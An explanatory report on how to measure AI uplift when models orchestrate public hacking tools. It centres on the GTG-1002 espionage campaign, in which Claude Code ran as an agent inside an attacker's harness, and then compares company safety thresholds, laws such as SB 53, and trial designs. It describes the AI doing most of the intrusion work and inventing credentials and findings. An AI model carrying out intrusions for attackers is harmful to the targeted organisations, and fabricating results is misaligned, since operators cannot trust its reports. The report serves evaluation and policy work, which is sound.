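# Measuring AI uplift from combining publicly available tools

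## Why combining public tools is hard to credit

AI uplift is the improvement in what a person or group can achieve because they have an AI system, measured against a stated alternative. AI companies and governments use the idea chiefly to judge whether a model would make a hacker, or someone attempting to build a biological weapon, more capable than a search engine and ordinary software already do. In the simplest case, a model tells someone a fact they could not have found. But a model can also make an attacker more capable without telling them anything new, by choosing, connecting, ordering and running tools that anyone can download. This is called orchestration, and the individual tools, techniques and pieces of knowledge it uses are called component capabilities. It is hard to credit a model with uplift from orchestration because every component was available before the model, so in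 principle someone could already have combined them.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much-debated example, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

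Claude Code worked here as an agent, an AI model that repeatedly uses software tools and decides its next step from the results. The group had built a harness around it (also called a scaffold), which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main transitions, but Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full account, Claude worked for one to four hours and human review took two to ten minutes.

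The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software, the kind that security professionals run against a network with its owner's permission. Its own programming went into connecting these tools to the model. Anthropic concluded from this that cyber capabilities "increasingly derive from orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation".

Anthropic itself reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Claude gave the operators login details that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempted intrusions failed and that the campaign produced no fundamentally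 new attack technique (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

### What the critics and Anthropic disagreed about

Many security specialists were unimpressed. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the techniques as "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that Anthropic had named none of the open-source tools, and that ready-made software for running such tools from a model was easy to find. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained of missing indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He also suggested that the invented results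 might explain why so few intrusions succeeded. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered that the company had shared indicators privately with partners. Everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's description.

Other critics questioned how much AI had added over existing tools. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that "similar efficiencies could be achieved with existing frameworks and scripting". Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University noted in the same article that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was more careful. In a post that CyberScoop reprinted, she wrote that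 outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Nobody had tested Mitrokotsa's prediction, and Easterly's complaint was that Anthropic had not published enough for anyone to do so.

Anthropic's case rested on the speed of the attack, the number of targets attacked in parallel and how few people it took. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham gave Congress the same figure as a preliminary estimate. Both men work for Anthropic, so their statements count as a single estimate.

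Several outsiders accepted that the techniques were old but still thought the campaign important. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that it was alarming how much of the orchestration the AI had driven itself. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified beside Graham before the House Committee on Homeland Security, made a similar argument. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the operation's impact as unknown but calls its autonomous execution a notable development. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, places the novelty in "orchestration and volume". Almost everyone in both camps agreed that the tools were public and that a model had done much of the work of combining them, but the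 camps disagreed about what the same group would have achieved without the model.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent does not settle that, because it is a share of work done, and a machine can do most of a job that its owner would have finished anyway by other means. The sources also differ on what it is a share of. It is "tactical operations" in the full account, "the campaign" in the announcement and campaign tasks in Graham's written testimony. Anthropic inferred the figure from request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity, which probably gives a lot of weight to fast, repetitive steps. The figure can hardly include the building of the harness, which Klein called the hardest part of the entire system. People did that work, and the group had finished it before any operator entered a target.

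### Four contributions an AI can make

In much of the argument, people talked past each other because they used "what the AI added" to mean several different things. A teacher who wants to take forty pupils by train from Naples to Copenhagen, for example, can find all the timetables, fares, group discount rules and hostels with free beds on the web. The school may still pay a travel agent, because very few teachers can turn all that public information into forty valid tickets that fit together.

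An AI system could help this teacher by supplying knowledge, such as a group fare she had never heard of. It could integrate tools by getting several national booking systems with different payment rules and ticket formats to produce one set of reservations. It could sequence the steps by booking the scarce sleeper berths before the daytime trains, then reworking the plan when a connection disappears. Or it could scale the work by doing all this for thirty schools in the same week. Each part of the plan was already public, so someone who checked the parts one by one would conclude that the AI had contributed nothing. Someone who looked only at the finished journey might credit the AI with all of it, although a free route-planning website would have done half the job.

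Supplying knowledge seems to have been the least important part of Claude's contribution to the GTG-1002 campaign. Practitioners already knew the techniques, and Anthropic itself described the group as well resourced and professional. Claude did contribute by researching particular weaknesses and writing code for particular targets, but skilled operators could presumably have looked up the same things more slowly. Beaumont's objection is strongest on this point. If new information were the only danger worth measuring, this campaign would hardly count.

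Integration, by contrast, was valuable, but the credit for it belongs largely to people, because human programmers connected the tools to the model. Anthropic's line about commodity resources is therefore true of the whole system, including the people, and is not a measurement of Claude. Integration has since become easier to obtain, and much of it is now a component capability itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding a state-sponsored group had to build in 2025.

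It is harder to say who did the sequencing. Within each stage, Claude chose its next action from the results of the last, and people decided whether to go on to the next stage. But Anthropic calls Claude the "orchestration system" and then, a paragraph later, says the framework's own logic tracked the state of the attack and managed the move from phase to phase. So conventional software, of the sort Mitrokotsa had in mind, did some of the ordering. The published account doesn't give enough detail to work out how much depended on the model's judgement. Later analysis by the company does suggest that ordering and chaining are worth examining. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that GTG-1002 used about as many catalogued techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers, yet gave it the maximum risk score because of how it chained them together.

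The evidence for scaling is better, though it also comes from Anthropic. The agents worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each, while a small human staff reviewed the results. Ordinary scripts can also run against thousands of machines, but they are bad at the work that differs from one target to the next, where someone has to read an unfamiliar system and decide what matters in it. If the model took over that reading at a tolerable error rate, it eased a constraint that scripting had left in place. Anthropic's caveat casts doubt on that error rate, and every invented finding takes up operators' time, which the group was trying to save.

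### How the parts combine, and the terms for measuring them

An intrusion has to pass through a series of stages to reach its goal, and security researchers call the series an attack chain. A little arithmetic shows why judging the stages one at a time can mislead. Suppose a chain has *n* stages, the attacker gets through each with probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the stages are independent. For *N* similar targets the expected number of successes is

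*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Knowledge, integration and sequencing raise the probabilities, and scaling raises *N*. With six stages at 80 percent each, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time. Raising each stage to 90 percent, a gain that might look unremarkable in a test of any single skill, doubles the figure to 53 percent. But if one stage is a bottleneck, stuck at 10 percent, the same improvement in the other five raises the total only from about 3 percent to 6, and even perfecting those five would raise it only to 10. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) bases its method on finding such bottlenecks in representative attack chains, so that testers focus on stages where a gain in AI capability would change the outcome.

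The same formula partly weakens the point about failed intrusions. In a made-up example, a ten-person team attacks six organisations and gets into three, while one operator with an AI system attacks thirty and also gets into three. The operator's success rate is 10%, compared with the team's 50%, but the operator has ten times as many successes per person. A low rate does count against the AI if a human team could have attacked the same thirty organisations with the same effort and got into more of them, or if the failures alerted defenders. Nobody has published figures on either for GTG-1002.

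The campaign lacks what experimenters call a comparison condition, which is whatever people would use in place of the AI system under test, such as web search, existing software or an older model. In trials with volunteers, researchers often give one group AI tools and the other only basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. A real attack has no second group to compare with. The choice of alternative matters a great deal when the components are public. An agent that runs network tools may look transformative compared with web search alone but only modestly convenient compared with a good script running the same tools, and both results could be correct.

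The word "uplift" leaves open what AI use is being compared with. Graham defined it for Congress as how much people benefit from using models compared with attempting the same outcome without them. Anthropic's September 2026 definition is how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. The first measures benefit to the user and the second damage to victims, and "without" could mean anything from a notebook to a full suite of automated tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces similar disagreements across organisations and objects that the word implies improvement, when giving people AI can have no effect or a negative one. For example, an operator could lose an afternoon checking passwords that the AI invented.

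Because real campaigns are hard to compare, most measurement of AI hacking ability takes place in exercises. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden string called a flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a person or an agent can safely attempt a whole attack chain. In a typical CTF challenge, the target is already chosen and the player knows it has a weakness, so the challenge mostly tests knowledge and some short-range sequencing. A range also tests integration and longer sequencing. Neither usually involves attacking thirty organisations at once, with defenders who respond and one tired operator deciding which of the agent's findings to believe.

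## What company thresholds and laws count as uplift

An evaluator has to know what a rule counts as uplift before deciding which exercise to run. A demonstration that a model can carry out a whole intrusion with public tools, however conclusive, would cross one company's threshold and be irrelevant to another's. Most of the rules come from the AI companies themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. In its framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each and describes what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. California, New York and the European Union have since built laws on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so wording that a company chose for its own use can now have legal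 consequences.

### Thresholds that orchestration can cross

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Automating a whole operation needs no new knowledge. If attackers were short of skilled staff and an agent with public tools can now do that work, the model has removed a bottleneck.

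OpenAI also requires every danger it tracks to be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Because the definition concerns outcomes, it doesn't rule out everything made from public tools. For example, an intrusion that ten experts could always have managed is net new if one amateur can now manage it. The wording is less clear about a model that makes a human team five times faster but can't finish an operation by itself. Such a model would seem to remove a bottleneck, but both of OpenAI's examples are about automation.

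Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most explicit about orchestration. One of the catastrophic outcomes it starts from is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes mass casualties or serious financial loss. In the matching scenario, an AI system contributes substantially to a break-in that uses a chain of techniques, for "significantly less cost and/or time than is feasible" without frontier AI. Meta includes "reliably orchestrating tools" among the capabilities that would make this possible. But its example is an agent that runs whole campaigns in well-defended, company-sized networks without setting off alarms, so an agent that broke in but set off alarms might not meet the threshold.

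Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. Google doesn't mention orchestration in the threshold, but a model that only increased the number of attempts could still qualify, because expected harm rises with the number of attempts as well as with the chance that each succeeds. This wording is the broadest of the three and the hardest to test, because an evaluator would have to turn a result on a simulated network into an estimate of real-world damage.

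OpenAI also defines cyber tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Tier 1, the lowest, covers help equivalent to public resources, and also material help to live operations that use "known attack methodologies". Tier 2, the middle tier, repeats the High threshold and adds that the uplift goes to small organisations. The GTG-1002 campaign closely matches one of the Tier 1 examples, a coordinated campaign against several organisations, but it also fits much of Tier 2 because Claude automated most of the work. An evaluator would therefore place such a system in Tier 1 or Tier 2 depending on whether they looked at the techniques or the labour.

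### Thresholds that also require something new

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Two readings are possible. An evaluator could discount whatever the model supplied that is already public, which would leave nothing if the model supplied only public techniques and ran only public tools. Or the evaluator could compare what people achieve using public tools with and without the model, in which case the model's skill at combining the tools would show up as a difference.

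Amazon describes uplift studies as checking whether a model improves people's performance over other existing resources, such as internet search and existing tools. On that wording alone, orchestrating public tools could count as uplift. But Amazon's cyber threshold also requires the uplift to let a moderately skilled person "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. A system that uses only publicly known flaws therefore stays below the threshold, however well it does everything else.

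OpenAI's Critical threshold is also hard to reach with orchestration alone. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal. An agent that runs familiar tools in a familiar order does neither. An unusual combination of familiar tools might count as a novel strategy, but OpenAI doesn't explain how unusual it would have to be.

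This ambiguity hardly mattered the one time OpenAI has announced a Critical rating. *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the company's Astra model that rating based mostly on evidence about finding and exploiting software flaws, some of them previously unknown. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, but it still judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds.

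Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyber offence, including orchestrated hacking like GTG-1002, which Anthropic itself reported. Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Anthropic leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents, and it assesses cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law.

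### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets no capability threshold of its own. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term determines what the framework has to cover. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

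SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The statute excludes certain risks from this definition, and two of the exclusions matter for public tools.

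One exclusion covers information that a model outputs if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't invoke it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion applies to information, and an agent that logs into a server and copies a database does more than provide information. No public manual contains the series of commands that the agent chose for that network, each in response to the result of the previous one. A lawyer could argue that a language model only outputs text and that each command is in a public manual, but covering the whole series would require a very broad reading of "substantially similar form."

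The other exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If the damage was done through someone else's scanner or password tool, the developer would still have to show that the model's contribution was immaterial. That raises the same question argued over in GTG-1002, about what the tools would have done without the model.

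The condition on human oversight is more likely to keep orchestrated attacks out of the definition. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people approved the main steps but could review hours of Claude's work in minutes, and a court could not use a benchmark to decide whether that is meaningful supervision. The financial test also requires the damage to come from a "single incident", and orchestration is particularly good at producing many medium-sized harms. Forty intrusions that cost $50 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but they would meet the test only if a court treated all forty as one incident.

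New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks, but its exclusions may differ from California's, so an evaluator working under New York law has to check them separately.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI's governance framework is also its public summary under the Code, and its description of cyber offence could cover orchestration. It describes the risk as a model enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or by increasing the impact of operations. OpenAI lists "attack scaling" as one way to increase that impact, alongside finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The description doesn't exclude public information or require humans to be absent.

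### The argument over public availability

The best argument for an exclusion like California's is that it keeps a rule from counting information against a model when people could find it with a search engine. Developers train models largely on public text, and models repeat it. Without some exclusion, a model would count as contributing to almost any attack whose author had asked it a question, and the label would no longer distinguish dangerous models from useful ones. The exclusion is also easy to apply, since a developer can look for the public source. It also protects the many security workers who use the same techniques every day to test their employers' networks.

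The best objection to subtracting public information when measuring uplift is that information can be public while the ability to use it is scarce. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is an example of a rule based on that scarcity. It applies to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Much of what such a specialist has read is in any university library, but a rule that subtracted everything in the library would overlook the ability to use it, which is the reason to hire a specialist.

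Both arguments are partly right, because the exclusion works for an answer that someone could have looked up but fails when a developer extends it to a long piece of work that someone could, in theory, have done. A rule can account for both cases. SecurityBrief UK describes a scale on which Anthropic rates jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak rates as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere or substantially cuts the skill or time they need. Orchestration can qualify under the second condition. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that identified it before its disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that identifies it now doesn't help them, because ordinary scanners already find it.

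Public availability can also matter after a model has crossed a threshold. When Google decides whether to release such a model, it considers what other public models can do. If similar models have few safeguards, it regards the added risk of its own release as probably low. This reasoning makes sense for each company on its own, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

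### One system under three rules

Suppose someone combines a model with ordinary security software. The system can use only techniques found in public manuals and flaws that have already been disclosed. Given the name of a company with reasonable defences, it completes a whole intrusion in a day for $400, where a team of four would have needed three weeks. Its operator has modest skills and approves two steps. The table shows how three rules would apply to this system and two variants.

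| Rule | As described | Without the human approvals | With the approvals, but able to find and exploit new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Amazon, cyber threshold | Does not cross | Does not cross | Probably crosses |
| SB 53, cyberattack branch | Probably outside | Inside, if one incident could do enough damage | Probably outside |

Under OpenAI's wording, the saving in skilled labour decides the result, and neither variant changes it. Amazon's threshold depends on whether the vulnerabilities are new, so removing the operator doesn't change the result. California's SB 53 depends on the operator's role and the size of the damage. Someone could therefore bring the original system within the law by deleting two approval prompts, which would take an afternoon and add nothing to what the model can do. Reporting only that the model "provides uplift" would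 not show whether it meets any of the three standards. An evaluator would also have to report the labour saved, whether any flaws are new, which decisions humans still make, and the plausible damage from one incident.

Even then, most of the rules don't specify how much uplift is enough. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Amazon's framework likewise gives no number for "material". If a trial found that people with a model completed intrusions 40% faster than people with the same public tools, Amazon could call the gain material or immaterial without contradicting its framework. Meta's "significantly less" and Google's "severe scale" are similarly open to interpretation. Companies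 can set more exact thresholds, as Anthropic does for automated research, where the test is whether models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost.

When a threshold has no number, a lot depends on what a company does with an inconclusive result. OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, more than three weeks before it concluded that it was (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. An ambiguous result on the same orchestration test could lead to precautions at OpenAI and none at Amazon.

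## Choosing what to compare the AI system with

Uplift is the difference between two results, so readers can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing what the AI system was compared with. In a hypothetical example, people with a set of public hacking tools complete a practice intrusion 10 percent of the time. They succeed 25 percent of the time if they also get a free open-weight model, which is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and 30 percent if they get a company's new model instead. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with the tools alone, but 5 compared with the free model. Both figures are correct, so a company that wanted to reassure people could publish the smaller one and a critic could publish the larger.

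The choice also affects how large a trial has to be. An experimenter would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 1,250 in each to have the same chance of detecting the 5-point difference. A trial of ordinary size that compared the new model with the free one would therefore probably find no significant difference, and a careless reader would conclude that the new model adds nothing.

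### Six possible comparisons

| What people have instead of the tested system | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No help | Everything the AI system supplies, including facts from any textbook |
| Web search | What AI adds for people who must find, install and connect the tools themselves |
| Public tools with conventional automation | What AI adds to software and scripts that attackers can already run |
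| A human expert | Whether AI can stand in for scarce skilled people |
| An older AI model | How far AI has improved since that model |
| A current open-weight model | What one release adds to the AI that anyone can already use |

Comparing the AI group with a group that has public tools and conventional automation comes closest to isolating orchestration, because both groups have the same component capabilities and only one has an AI system to combine them. Without the automation, the measured uplift would include work that a simple script could have done, which was Mitrokotsa's complaint about the GTG-1002 campaign. Even with it, the AI group may do better partly because the model supplies knowledge that the other group lacks. A tester could reduce that effect by giving both groups a briefing that names every technique the exercise needs. If the AI group still did much better, most of the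 difference would probably come from connecting and ordering the tools. To measure scaling as well, the tester would have to give each group several targets and a deadline.

Web search is a common comparison in trials with volunteers, but it makes uplift from orchestration hard to isolate. A volunteer with a browser can download the same tools as the AI-assisted group but spend the whole afternoon installing them, so part of the measured uplift may come only from help with installation. Search engines also now put AI-written answers above their links, so a tester who wants an AI-free group has to specify which kind of search the group can use.

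A comparison with no help at all mainly gives a lower bound on what attackers can do without the AI system, since every real attacker has a search engine. A comparison with an expert is easy to misread, because beginners may gain a great deal from the AI system and still do no better than an expert without it, which someone could report as zero uplift. A better design gives one group of beginners the AI system and another group an expert to consult.

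Companies can easily compare a new model with their own previous one, but the older model may not stay the same. Providers update models and safety filters without telling users, and may withdraw a model. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same. If the tester runs it in the same harness as the new model, with the same tools and budget, the difference in results shows how much better the new model is at the whole job, including orchestration. This comparison doesn't show how much AI orchestration itself adds, because both setups include it.

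### What experimenters say about the choice

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues contacted 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, studies of how AI access affects human performance. Two researchers independently coded each transcript to identify common themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, and seven of the 16 dealt with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Split into two groups, 110 people are slightly too few to detect the 20-point difference in the invented example and far too few to detect the 5-point one. Most interviewees worked in the United States and only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about the difficulties experimenters meet than about what companies do in private.

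The interviewees described very different comparison groups. Some studies limited people to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others let them consult human experts or use alternative software. The comparison is hard to define because a language model joins many tools that people already use, some of which were called AI when they were new, rather than replacing a single one. One interviewee gave the example of trials of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so researchers have to specify whether the comparison group keeps it.

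Even a well-chosen comparison can fail if participants don't stick to the tools they were assigned. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. In the invented example, suppose a fifth of the tools-only group secretly used the free model. Their success rate would rise from 10 to 13 percent, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 17. Some experimenters hand out restricted laptops, and some offer an amnesty afterwards so that they can exclude data from participants who admit to cheating.

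To make studies easier to compare, interviewees suggested that experimenters state which technology or way of working the AI replaces, and that the field agree on standard packages for common settings. For cyber offence, such a package might list the permitted tools, the scripts and the exact version of any open-weight model. They also wanted the reference point to match the decision the result will inform. This would help with thresholds like Amazon's, because Amazon requires uplift beyond "publicly available research or tools" but doesn't say whether a free AI model is one of those tools.

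### Two published designs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. People alone still get web search, documentation and other ordinary resources, because taking these away would make the AI look better than it is. The main measure is a ratio,

*U* = *HAI* / *H*,

where *HAI* is performance with AI and *H* is human performance without it. A second ratio, *S* = *HAI* / max(*H*, *AI*), compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone. In the invented example, *U* is 3 against the public tools. If the new model working by itself succeeded 28 percent of the time, *S* would be about 1.07, so the people would be adding little to what the agent could do without them. A trial without the AI-alone condition would miss this.

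The ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it can mislead when the baseline is very low or fairly high. If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has created a new capability, but it could also be chance. If the true success rate without AI is 10 percent, a group of 20 people will have no successes about 12 percent of the time. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so *U* can't exceed 1/*H*. Vaccaro and colleagues offer *U* ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. If the baseline is a free model with which people already succeed 25 percent of the time, even a perfect system would only reach a *U* of 4. Anyone who uses the ratio should publish the success rates with it.

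*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a different distinction, between planning with AI from the start and using it to improve an existing plan. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 teams of non-experts write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group of teams planned without an AI model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A second group never used the model, and a third planned only with it. Teams working without the model had a traditional search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

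The researchers calculated two kinds of uplift from these groups. Generative uplift is the difference between first-day plans written with the model and first-day plans written without it. Revisionist uplift is how much the first group's plans improved on the second day. The two can differ a lot, and in at least one of the four domains they moved in opposite directions. Generative uplift is closer to the situation of a beginner, and revisionist uplift is closer to that of an established group that adds AI to its methods, as GTG-1002 seems to have done.

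Some of the improvement in the revisionist measure may have come from an extra day's work, because no group revised its plans on the second day with only a search engine. To reduce this problem, the study calls uplift "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality increases in both comparisons by at least a tenth of its range, and the increases are statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But requiring uplift in both comparisons makes it easier to miss a model that helps in only one of the two ways. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such strict corrections, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A company that uses the stricter rule will find material uplift less often.

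Amazon's researchers compared what people achieved using the model with what people achieved using public tools. They didn't subtract public facts from the model's answers, so skill at combining public information could count as uplift. However, their participants only wrote plans, which can show whether someone put the steps in a sensible order, but not whether an agent could have run the tools and recovered when one failed.

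### The dispute over a moving baseline

Neither design gives the comparison group a free AI model. This matters more each year as the best free model improves. An evaluator can compare each new model with the best public models available at the time, or with a baseline fixed at an earlier date, such as the end of 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

The argument for a moving baseline is that it suits release decisions. A company deciding whether to publish a model can't withdraw models that others have already published, so it can prevent only the harm that its own model adds. Google reasons in roughly this way when it considers what other public models can do. An old baseline can also become unrealistic. A company that judges a model dangerous because it beats the search engines of 2022 has learned little about whether withholding it would protect anyone.

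The main objection is that a series of small results can hide a large change if the reference point rises with the technology. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six releases in a row each add 5 points to an attacker's chance of success compared with the best free model of the day, and that free models catch up before each new release. Every company can truthfully report an uplift of 5 points, even though the attacker's chance of success has risen by 30 points over the six releases.

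A fixed baseline would show that rise, and some of the rules tend to favour one. Google's cyber threshold uses a baseline without generative AI, and California's law doesn't let a developer excuse its model's output by pointing to another foundation model. But researchers can't recreate the conditions of 2022, because volunteers have since learned to use AI and ordinary software increasingly includes it. One interviewee warned that even the same people would perform differently six months later simply because they had become more familiar with language models.

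A fixed baseline is much easier to keep for agents working without people. A laboratory can store a downloaded model with a set of tools, scripts and simulated targets, then run the stored system beside each new one. The stored model won't improve or start refusing requests. This comparison can measure AI progress since the laboratory saved the model, though it can't reproduce the period before capable AI.

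Much of the dispute would disappear if evaluators published the success rate for each condition as well as the difference between them. If the rates are 10, 25 and 30 percent, a company can use the 5-point difference to decide on a release, and a government can use the 20-point difference to plan its defences. This requires a third group, which is expensive with human participants. With agents, a third group mostly takes more computing time, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

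### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

How much the moving baseline changes a result depends on how far the best free model is behind the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short security tasks and simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the leading closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

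The longer gap on the simulated attack is more relevant to orchestration, because the model has to sustain a plan across many steps. If the gap is real, a comparison based on short tasks makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are at running a whole operation. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular security skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

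Other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. The leading models' time horizon had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. In the same study, raising one closed model's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is larger than the gap between open and closed models, so a comparison that gives the two models different budgets may mostly reflect the difference in budgets.

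In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a more recent figure in *The Epoch Brief*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several security tests. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, a lag of six to seven months. The leading closed models had reached 171. Epoch warned that some scores come from only a few tests. Its estimate differs from AISI's, but this doesn't show that the gap has widened, since the two groups used different tests and models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of only four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, so a general figure may understate the gap on cyber tasks.

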